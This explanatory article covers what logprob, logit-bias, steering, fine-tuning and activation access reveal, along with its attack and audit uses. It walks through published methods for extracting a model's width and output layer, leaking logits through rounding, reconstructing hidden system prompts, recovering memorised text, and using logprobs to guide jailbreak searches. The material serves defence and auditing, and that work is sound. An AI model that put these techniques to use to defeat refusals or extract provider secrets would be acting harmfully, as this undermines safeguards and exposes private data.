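# What logprob, fine-tuning, steering and activation access gives attackers and auditors

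## What kinds of access lie between a chat window and the full weights?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on a large body of writing. The weights determine which text the model treats as likely to come next. Companies that sell access to a model often keep the weights on their own servers. The public types into a chat window, and software firms send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Either way, the customer sends text and gets text back.

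A company can give people more access than a chat window provides while keeping the weights on its own servers. It can return the probabilities behind each word of a reply, or let a customer make particular words more or less likely. It can train the model on a customer's examples and host the result. It can also show a researcher the numbers inside the network while it runs, or let the researcher change them.

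That person may be an attacker, who wants to make the model do what its developer trained it not to do, or to learn what the developer keeps private. Or the person may be an auditor, meaning anyone outside the developer who tests the model's safety, such as a company, a government institute or an academic. Attackers and auditors often want the same access, and knowing which part of the model each kind of access reaches helps explain why.

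### One sentence through a model

A model given the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (five of them here), and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions, so that "cat" and "sat" can affect what the model computes at the final "the", and produces new lists of numbers, called activations, for the next layer. A large model computes thousands of activations at every position in every layer, but this example uses only two, and the last layer's activations at the final "the" are (2, 1).

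The model next computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could follow. The vocabulary in this example has only four tokens, while real ones have tens of thousands or more. Each token has its own row of output weights, and its logit is found by multiplying each weight in that row by the matching activation and adding the results. The row for "mat" is (1, 1), so its logit is 1×2 + 1×1 = 3.

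| Next token | Output weights | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | −0.44 |
| sofa | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | −1.44 |
| floor | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| roof | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | −3.44 |

Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, which is about 31.2 here. The probability of token *i* is therefore e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*, where *z* stands for the logits. The logprob is the natural logarithm of that probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token.

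Finally, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or picks the most likely one. Many APIs offer a "temperature" setting, which divides the logits before the softmax. A low temperature favours the most likely token, and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. If the draw gives "mat", the software adds it to the sentence and repeats the procedure for the next token.

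Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. Logprobs therefore give the difference between any two logits, but not the logits themselves. For example, "mat" leads "sofa" by 1 in both the logit and logprob columns.

### Where each kind of access takes hold

Returned logprobs reveal the last column of the table in one request. Someone who sees only text would have to estimate those figures by sending the same request many times and counting the results. In a hundred tries, "floor" would appear about nine times and "roof" about three. According to *Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's API reference, a customer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, each with its logprob.

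Logit bias works one step earlier. The customer names a token and a number, and the software adds the number to that token's logit before it draws. On OpenAI's scale, a value near −100 should ban the token and a value near 100 should force it. A bias of +2 on "floor" raises its logit from 1 to 3, the same as "mat", and each then has a 41% chance. The bias doesn't change the other tokens' probabilities relative to one another, so "mat" is still 2.7 times as likely as "sofa".

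Access to activations extends further back, to the pair (2, 1) and all the layers before it. Reading them can reveal information that the model computes but doesn't show in its reply. For example, a probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether the request has a harmful purpose.

Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. In the example, adding (−3, 1) to the activations (2, 1) gives (−1, 2). The four logits change to 1, −1, 2 and −5, and "floor" becomes the most likely token at 70%, although nobody specified that token. The change was made along a direction in the activations, and in a real model a direction may correspond to something much broader than one word, such as a tone or a tendency to refuse. Researchers usually make the change in a middle layer, so that it affects every later layer.

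Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights. Suppose it changes the output row for "floor" from (0, 1) to (1, 2). The logit for "floor" is then 4 and its probability is 66%.

| | mat | sofa | floor | roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Logit bias of +2 on "floor" | 41% | 15% | 41% | 2% |
| Steering by (−3, 1) | 26% | 4% | 70% | under 0.1% |
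| Fine-tuning of the "floor" weights | 24% | 9% | 66% | 1% |

Steering and fine-tuning have similar effects on this one sentence, but they differ in how long they last and how widely they apply. A logit bias or steering vector affects only the requests that include it. Fine-tuned weights persist, and they also affect sentences that were never in the training data. For example, a different text that ends in the activations (1, 0) gave "floor" a logit of 0 before the training and gives it a logit of 1 after. Real fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the network, so the activations shift as well. When a customer trains a model on one narrow behavior, the model can pick up others.

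### Three ways to fine-tune

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts together with the answers it wants. Training raises the logprob of each token in those answers by reducing the negative logprob. In the example, with "floor" as the wanted word, the negative logprob falls from 2.44 to 0.42.

Preference-based fine-tuning, usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked. Training increases the preferred answer's logprob minus the other answer's, measured against the same difference in a frozen copy of the starting model. If the customer prefers "floor" to "mat", the difference starts at −2 and training raises it to +1.

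In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader but no answers. The grader is a program or another model that scores the answers the model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns from text it wrote itself, and the customer influences what it learns by choosing the grader.

A fine-tuning API is a service that tunes a model on the provider's servers and hosts the result there, so the customer never sees the weights.

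### What attackers and auditors are after

Attackers have two aims, which need different kinds of access. One is to make a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse, such as requests for help with weapons. This is called a safety-removal attack, and it requires a way to change a logit, an activation or the weights. The other aim is to extract secrets, such as facts about the model's design or text it memorised in training. Read access is often enough for this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who works out a model's size and architecture from the logprobs it returns.

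An audit can go wrong in two ways. Charnock and colleagues worry most about false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability, but they also include false positives, where the evaluator overstates the danger. Auditors also work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, including ability that it hides or refuses to use, and they check what a company claims about its own product.

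Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only send text and read replies is badly placed to audit a model. The number of possible inputs is enormous, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and ordinary test sets tend to miss inputs that get past a model's safeguards or set off hidden triggers planted in training. If a dangerous request fails, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the reply when the model would have complied. A developer that knows the test questions can also patch the model's behaviour on those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

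Not everyone agrees that more access is the remedy. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. But the claim was about source code, from which an auditor can learn fairly little about a language model, because what the model has learned is in its weights.

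Auditors and attackers use some of the same methods, which complicates setting rules on access. An auditor who wants to know what a model could do for a criminal may fine-tune it until it stops refusing, as the criminal would. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters learns things that would help an adversary if they leaked, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals in a cyberattack. They think leaks are unlikely and that contracts and technical controls can manage the risks. They base this judgement more on practice in other industries than on a record of such audits in AI, where deep outside access has been rare.

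### Black, grey and white boxes

People who write about access usually sort it by colour, with terms from software testing. Casper and colleagues give the definitions that later work has adopted:

- **Black-box access** lets a user design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inner workings. Their examples for neural networks are input embeddings (the lists of numbers a model looks up for its tokens), activations and sampling probabilities.
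- **White-box access** is full access to the system: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. A gradient is a set of numbers that tells how a small change in each weight or input would change the output.

Another category, outside-the-box access, covers information about the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results. An auditor can have a lot of this information and no technical access, or the reverse.

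By these definitions, anyone who publishes a model's weights gives everyone white-box access, and a provider that returns logprobs gives every paying customer limited grey-box access. "Black-box" access also includes more than the public gets through a chat window. Charnock and colleagues apply the term to evaluators who can read the model's written reasoning, or who can query a version with its refusals removed and its filters off.

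Fine-tuning does not fit neatly into either white-box or grey-box access. Casper and colleagues include it in their definition of white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues repeat that definition. But Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, a very light shade of grey-box access in which a user can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. Their table of techniques allows fine-tuning under de facto white-box access, along with gradient-based attacks, attacks that alter activations, and the study of internal mechanisms. Copying the weights is the only technique in the table that requires true white-box access.

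A commercial fine-tuning API gives even less access. Its customer sees no gradients or activations, cannot run arbitrary processes, and often can inspect the resulting model only by talking to it. "Limited access to the inner workings" describes this better than "full access to the system", so a reader could fairly classify the service as grey-box, even though the customer can change every answer the model gives. Activations are also hard to classify because they appear in the definitions of both grey-box and white-box access. Presumably, limited access to some activations is grey-box and unrestricted access to all of them is white-box, but nobody has defined the boundary.

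The black-, grey- and white-box scale measures how much a person can see, but what they can change matters at least as much for safety. Logprobs and activation readings let someone observe a model, while logit bias, steering and fine-tuning let them intervene, and they can do so drastically while seeing almost nothing. The labels are still useful shorthand, and Charnock and colleagues base three levels of auditor access, AL1 to AL3, on them. But readers who learn that an audit was "grey-box" still have to ask what the auditor could do.

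### What OpenAI offers the public

OpenAI's documentation shows how much of this an ordinary customer could buy in December 2026, and how much the company has taken away.

Logprobs have become scarce among OpenAI's top models. The September 3 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which announced GPT-6 Astra, states that the model supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. The GPT-6 models are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and customers can set how much effort goes into it. OpenAI's migration guide, *Using GPT-6*, states that a request must leave out logprob settings unless this effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they never return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one, and the rule implies that they can return logprobs when they answer without reasoning. The changelog entry for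 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, does not mention logprobs.

The logprobs that auditors can still get come from smaller models with reasoning turned off, and they may be a poor guide to how even the same model behaves when it reasons first.

Support for logit bias is less clear. OpenAI still lists the setting on its reference page but warns that support differs between models, particularly among newer reasoning models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists both logprobs and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models in documentation that covers models up to GPT-5.5. Microsoft also withholds the raw reasoning from customers, offers a summary, and warns that trying to extract the original by other means may lead to suspension.

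OpenAI's reference page has no setting that returns or alters activations. The GPT-6 guide advertises "mid-turn steering", but this means sending the model further written instructions while it works, which is ordinary text input and unrelated to activation steering.

| Access | Place in the path | Colour, after Casper and colleagues | OpenAI's public offer, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | After the softmax | Grey | None from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol; from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only without reasoning |
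| Logit bias | Logits | Not classified | A setting exists; support depends on the model |
| Reading activations | Inside the layers | Grey or white, by extent | No setting |
| Steering | Inside the layers | White or de facto white | No setting |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | White or de facto white | Existing active customers only, until January 6, 2027 |

The last row describes a service that OpenAI is phasing out. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers it was restricting self-serve fine-tuning and closed it to organisations that had never used it. On July 2, it also excluded organisations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to create new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's deprecations page lists these dates but gives no reason. According to Tessl, a software company, an email to developers explained the decision by referring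 to OpenAI's newest models. Neither account connects the decision with misuse.

Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the model they are based on. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their tuned copies. Somebody who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the tuned model for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which it says is possible in some cases. Reinforcement fine-tuning may already have ended in practice. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model available for it, and OpenAI had announced that o4-mini would shut down on October 23, 2026.

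## What can an attacker extract from logprobs and logit bias?

Logprobs and logit bias involve only the last step of a model's computation, but attackers can learn a good deal about the rest from it. In 2024, researchers with ordinary customer access measured the size of OpenAI models with undisclosed designs and copied one layer from each of two of them. Attackers can also use probabilities to guess hidden instructions, recover memorised text, train an imitation of the model and search for prompts that defeat its refusals.

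### Why logits reveal a model's width

A model's width, or hidden size, is the number of activations that reach the output layer at each position. The model in the earlier example had a width of two. Suppose we add a fifth token, "rug", to its vocabulary, with output weights (−1, 1), and an attacker collects the logits that follow three different texts.

| Next token | Output weights | Text A, activations (2, 1) | Text B, activations (1, 0) | Text C, activations (4, 3) |
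|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| sofa | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| floor | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| roof | (1, −2) | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| rug | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of logits, not the weights or activations. In every row, the logit for text C is three times the logit for text A minus twice the logit for text B, because the activations (4, 3) are three times (2, 1) minus twice (1, 0) and the output layer only multiplies and adds. Any further text would also give a column that the attacker could build from A and B. So however many columns the attacker collects, only two are independent, which is the same as the width.

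In general, the logits are **W***h*, where *h* is the list of activations and **W** is the table of output weights, with one row per token and one column per activation. The logits for all possible texts therefore span at most as many dimensions as *h* has entries, a number called the model's width. This limit is easy to detect because real models have vocabularies far larger than their widths. The first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

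APIs return logprobs, which are logits minus a constant that differs for each column. An attacker can remove this constant by subtracting the logprob of "mat" from the logprobs of the other four tokens in the same column. For text C, this gives −3, −4, −9 and −8, which are still three times the differences for A minus twice those for B.

Rounding errors mean that real columns never match exactly, so researchers calculate how far the collected columns spread in each independent direction and look for a sharp drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models and got the width right to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 and concluded that the model actually uses only 757 dimensions.

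The same columns also give the attacker a version of the output weights. An attacker who labels text A's activations as (1, 0) and text B's as (0, 1) can read off a row of weights for each token, such as (3, 1) for "mat" and (2, 1) for "sofa". These rows produce the right logits with the relabelled activations, but they are not the true weights because they use different coordinates. The attacker can't determine the developer's coordinates from the logits alone.

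### Recovering probabilities that the API withholds

This method needs logits for thousands of tokens, but in early 2024 OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only five at a time. An attacker could use logit bias to get the rest. After text A, the logit of "roof" is 3 below that of "mat". Adding 10 to it moves "roof" to the top of the list, 7 above "mat". The API then returns both logprobs, and subtracting the added 10 from their difference gives the original difference of −3. With five logprobs per reply, each request can measure four tokens against one reference token.

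The attacker can do this even if the API returns no logprobs, provided that it always picks the most likely token. The attacker raises the bias on "roof" until the output changes from "mat" to "roof". This happens when the bias reaches 3, so the gap between the two tokens is 3.

The search is quick because each answer halves the range in which the switch can lie. Ten requests narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1, and twenty narrow it to about 0.0001. The number of requests needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the starting range to the error the attacker will accept. Once the attacker has the gaps for all tokens, they can compute the probabilities, which must add up to one. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris et al., 2023) describes this search.

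Repeating the search for each of 100,000 tokens takes many requests. Carlini and colleagues noted that every reply shows which token in the whole vocabulary scored highest after the bias was applied, so a single request can test many tokens at once. Their best method without logprobs needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five logprobs.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the other way to reduce the number of requests. An attacker who already has columns A and B doesn't have to measure all of C. They can work out the multipliers, 3 and −2, from the logits for "mat" and "sofa", then use them to calculate the other three logits. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the paper estimates that getting a full set of probabilities this way takes about 800 requests instead of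 at least 20,000. The attacker has to collect the starting columns first, but anyone can publish them for others to reuse.

### The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to try their attack on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
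| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the output layers of ada and babbage almost exactly, apart from the unknown coordinates. It did not try to extract the GPT-3.5 layers because it wanted to protect their weights, and it deleted the layers it had extracted.

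Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently and published a figure for a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the measured figure too high. Since open models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, they also guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo might use a similar number for each token. The measurement is sound as an upper limit, but the 4,096 estimate assumes a power of two, and OpenAI didn't always use one, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. The parameter estimate is even less certain because it depends on the estimated width and a comparison with open models.

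An attacker gains little directly from this information. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the output layer, and no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. Knowing the width mainly helps competitors, who can use it to estimate the model's size. The attack is important because it was the first to extract exact parameters from a commercial language model and needed only two settings that looked harmless.

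According to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited how customers could use logprobs and logit bias in the same request. This made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible, because the search for the switching point still works with logit bias alone. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

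### Leaks through rounding

Newer attacks exploit the fact that computers store each logit with a limited number of binary digits, so logits can take only certain values. A 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, while the 16-bit format BF16 keeps 8, so its possible values are much further apart. Logprobs are the logits minus one shared constant, which shifts the values but doesn't change the spacing between them.

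In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. They look for a constant that shifts all 20 returned logprobs to values a particular format can represent exactly. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The number format is a minor secret, but the method doesn't need logit bias, so the 2024 restrictions don't stop it.

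Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recover the logits themselves using only the model's choice of token. Earlier attacks could find only the gaps between logits, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the switching points.

Their method relies on the fact that the marks get further apart as numbers grow. A decimal example shows why this helps. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits, so it can store 9.63 but has to round 10.13 to 10.1. One model gives two tokens the logits 9.9 and 9.0, and another gives them 9.4 and 8.5. The gap is 0.9 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. Now the attacker adds 0.2 to the first token and 1.13 to the second:

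| | First token | Second token | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 9.9 and 9.0 | 10.1 | 10.13, stored as 10.1 | Tie |
| Logits 9.4 and 8.5 | 9.6 | 9.63 | Second token |

With exact arithmetic, the second token would win both times. Rounding produces a tie in the first model, and if the software breaks ties in favour of the first token, the two models give different replies. The reply therefore shows whether the totals have passed 10. Real computers work in binary, so the spacing changes at powers of two. A series of such comparisons can locate a logit exactly, and Chen and Gong prove that 52 requests are enough for a pair of 32-bit logits. An attacker who already knows all the gaps can calculate every other logit from one exact value.

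The proof assumes that the attacker can set a separate bias for each token and roughly knows the range of the logits. It also assumes that the software always picks the token with the highest total of logit and bias, settles ties in a fixed order and adds the bias in a single 32-bit step. The logits must stay exactly the same each time the attacker repeats the request.

Chen and Gong tested the method on 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. When it searched over several ranges, it recovered the logits for 632 of 704 inputs and gave no wrong answers. They then ran a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on three widely used serving programs (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp). The method succeeded on all 128 inputs with each program and took about 119 requests per input. They ran all these systems themselves and did not test a commercial service.

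A commercial service would probably be harder to attack. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size, the logits shifted slightly, and most of the recovered values changed too. A busy provider batches requests from many customers, and the attacker can't control how they are grouped.

The practical gain is also modest. Combined with the 2024 method, the exact logits fill in a component of the output layer that the gaps leave out. Chen and Gong demonstrated this on a toy model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, using about 1.4 million token choices.

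To fix this, they propose subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. In the decimal example, both models would then start from 0 and −0.9, and no bias could tell them apart. Subtracting after adding the bias would not work, because the rounding would already have happened. In their tests, the change removed every difference that the attack relied on. It also left the chosen token the same under all 9,216 random biases they tried, although it can change the choice when two tokens are almost exactly tied.

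### Hidden prompts

Many companies build products by giving a model private instructions, called a system message, which the model reads before the customer's text. Those instructions affect the probability of every token in the reply, so the probabilities contain some information about them.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a second model to reconstruct the hidden prompt from these traces, using the probabilities at a series of steps in the reply. Using many steps helps because a detail in the prompt may not affect the output until several words into the answer. The 2024 work on width made this practical by showing that an attacker can reconstruct GPT-3.5 Turbo's full set of about 100,000 probabilities from roughly 4,600 of them.

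The method recovered 51% of ordinary hidden prompts word for word from Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On a set of programming requests unlike its training data, it recovered 60%, up from 17%. It recovered only 33% of ordinary prompts word for word from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. The researchers suspect that the newer model's more thorough safety and instruction training makes its prompts harder to recover.

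System messages, which an attacker would most want, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues scored each guess by how many words it shared with the real message, on a scale where 100 is a complete match. On two collections of system messages, their logprob method scored 38 and 34 against Llama 2 Chat, while a method that reads only the text of replies scored 25 and 32. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the logprob method's scores to 51 and 44, which is enough to reveal the subject of a message but not its wording.

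The method also transfers badly. When the researchers trained it on one model and used it on another developer's model, the text-only method did much better. An attacker who wants to read prompts from a commercial model would therefore have to train on that model's own probabilities. The experiments used about 2 million prompts for training, so logprobs mainly help someone who can collect them in bulk.

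### Memorised training data

Models memorise some of their training text, including private emails and passages from books. An attacker can often extract this text by giving the model the start of a passage and letting it continue. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) ask how many attempts this would take in the worst case, and how much that number depends on what the API reveals.

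The number of attempts an attacker needs to extract a passage can be estimated from where each correct next token ranks among the model's candidates. If every correct token ranks first, the passage comes out on the first attempt. If a correct token ranks second, an attacker who controls how the API draws tokens can raise its chance to one half at most. A 50-token passage in which three tokens rank second and the rest rank first would take about eight attempts. The estimate assumes that the attacker can optimize the draw only for tokens whose probabilities the API returns, so returning fewer probabilities means more attempts.

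In a test on book text with Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker could extract 20% of passages within about 4 billion (2^32) attempts. Extra training that discouraged the model from repeating its sources cut this share to 0.4%. Also limiting the returned probabilities reduced it to 0.03%.

These figures are for an attacker who already knows the passage and picks the ideal settings for every token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no real attacker could do that, so the benefit of limiting probabilities may be smaller in practice than the drop from 0.4% to 0.03% suggests. Limiting probabilities also doesn't protect the passages a model has memorised best, since the model outputs them as plain text.

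### Training a copy

A competitor can train its own model to imitate another model's answers, which researchers call distillation. Each answer is far more informative when it includes probabilities. From a text-only reply of "mat" to "The cat sat on the", the copy learns that "mat" is a reasonable word. The probabilities from the original four-token example also show that "sofa" is about a third as likely and that "roof" is a poor choice. Without logprobs, an attacker would need roughly 800 replies to estimate the 9% chance of "floor" to within about one percentage point.

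Finlayson and colleagues list distillation among the uses of full probabilities, and their shortcut makes those probabilities cheaper to collect. They don't expect this to do much harm, because people could already copy models in other ways. Carlini and colleagues were similarly unconcerned in 2024, when they judged that copying a model was generally no cheaper than training one. That judgement depends on prices, and training a leading model now costs much more. But a copy can also learn from text alone, so withholding logprobs slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

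### Searching for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Finding one by trial and error is difficult because the text of a refusal doesn't show how close the prompt came to working.

Logprobs turn that yes-or-no result into a score. Suppose the chance that the model starts to comply rises from 0.01% to 0.1% between the two versions. The model will almost certainly refuse both times, but the attacker can see the improvement. A program can then make steady progress by keeping only the changes that raise the score. With text alone, the attacker would need thousands of replies to notice the same improvement. Fine-tuning services that report how well training is going can provide a similar score.

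The best-known results date from 2024. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used logprobs to guide their search and reported a 100% attack success rate on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a range of open models, as judged by GPT-4. But they also reached 100% with other methods on Anthropic's Claude models, which returned no logprobs. Later that year, Hughes and colleagues reported in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* an attack that used only the models' replies. It tried up to 10,000 random variations of each request and succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

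So by the end of 2024, attackers could do without logprobs if they were willing to send more requests. It is harder to tell how many requests logprobs save, because these attacks also differed in many other ways. The models tested are also out of date, and a provider today may notice an account that sends thousands of variations on one harmful request. If providers get better at noticing this, logprobs could become more of an advantage again, because attackers would have more reason to limit their attempts.

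### What withholding logprobs protects

Logit bias matters more than logprobs for extracting the secrets in a model's output layer. An attacker who loses only logprobs has to send more requests, but without logit bias they can't measure the probabilities of most tokens in the vocabulary. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full probabilities without logit bias. Nazir and colleagues note that removing logit bias would also block their attack on hidden prompts but make the API less useful.

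Customers use logit bias, for example, to keep a model from producing certain words. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would serve that purpose without letting anyone measure a logit. They also show that a provider can disguise a model's width by adding small random components to the last layer, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

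Withholding logprobs does more to hinder attacks that use the most likely tokens directly. Without logprobs, Zhang and colleagues' method for finding the number format has no input, someone trying to copy the model gets one word instead of 20 probabilities, and a jailbreak search loses the score that guides it. Providers differ on whether withholding them is worth the inconvenience to customers. Liu and colleagues list Gemini as returning up to 20 logprobs and Claude as returning none, and OpenAI has withdrawn them from its top models.

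None of these defences protects a secret that the model will reveal in its text output. Attackers can use text alone to extract hidden prompts and memorised passages, copy a model, or jailbreak it. Text-only jailbreaks worked nearly as well as the alternatives two years ago. Finlayson and colleagues would rather providers left the access in place, because customers can use the same measurements to detect when a company has changed its model without telling them.

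## What can an auditor learn from logprobs?

An audit result applies only to the model the auditor tested, and a provider can change that model without changing its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, but the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not tell whether their results still held.

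OpenAI's API attaches a label called a system fingerprint to replies, but the label is too unstable to use as a version number. Ristea and Mavroudis observed it 69,600 times over two months and found this problem with all six model names they followed, even those that included a date. Auditors therefore have to look for changes in what the model returns, and logprobs are very good for this. Logprobs can also show how much text a model has memorised, make some benchmark scores more precise and help estimate how often a model does something rare.

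### Has the model changed?

With text alone, an auditor can collect replies to the same prompts from two sources, such as an API and a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares pairs of replies by counting the positions where both have the same token. If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources should match about as often as replies from the same source. If they match clearly less often, the models differ. The auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and repeats the count each time to learn how large a gap chance alone would produce.

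Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantising them, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test typically detected an alteration 77% of the time. They then tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model served by one company. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs. The company may have quantised the model or made a mistake in the software that draws the tokens.

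A provider that wants to hide a cheaper model can use it for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when a quantised model wrote one reply in five, the same test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. They also trained classifiers to tell a quantised model's writing from the original's, and these did no better than chance.

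Logprobs make small changes to a model much easier to see. In the four-token example, suppose an update raises the logit of "floor" from 1 to 1.1. The chance of "floor" rises from 8.7% to 9.5%. An auditor who counts replies would need about 19,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. The logprob of "floor" rises from −2.44 to −2.35, which an auditor could see with a single request if APIs returned exactly the same values every time.

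The same prompt to an unchanged model can return slightly different logprobs, depending on the other requests the provider is processing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce this noise by averaging. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logprobs of the most likely tokens. After ten requests to each version of a model, they calculate how far each token's average logprob has moved and average these distances. They then shuffle the measurements between the two versions to test whether the result could be chance. The auditor needs only an earlier set of measurements, not a copy of the model, so this also works on models with secret weights.

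One study used 290 altered versions of five open models to compare methods for detecting model changes. Each method's score was how often it rated a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 50%. Logprob tracking scored 92% and could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

A later method gets most of this sensitivity from text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts after which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the top token, but tiny variations in the computation make it alternate between the two. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie and stop the alternation.

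| Method | What the auditor needs | New requests per test | Score on altered models | Endpoints with suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching replies | Text | 250 | 67% | 11 of 31 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 1,000 | 88% | Not tried |
| Near-tied prompts | Text at temperature zero | 15 | 90% | 8 of 53 in 23 days |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 10 | 92% | 29 of 189 in four months |

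The score for near-tied prompts comes from a different set of altered models, so it is only roughly comparable. The requests also differ in length. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending "x" once an hour costs $0.14 a year, while collecting one reply an hour to each of the 25 prompts costs $146.

It is unclear how many of the suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about early cases. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. One of the eight changes found with near-tied prompts is well supported, because Together AI recorded in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

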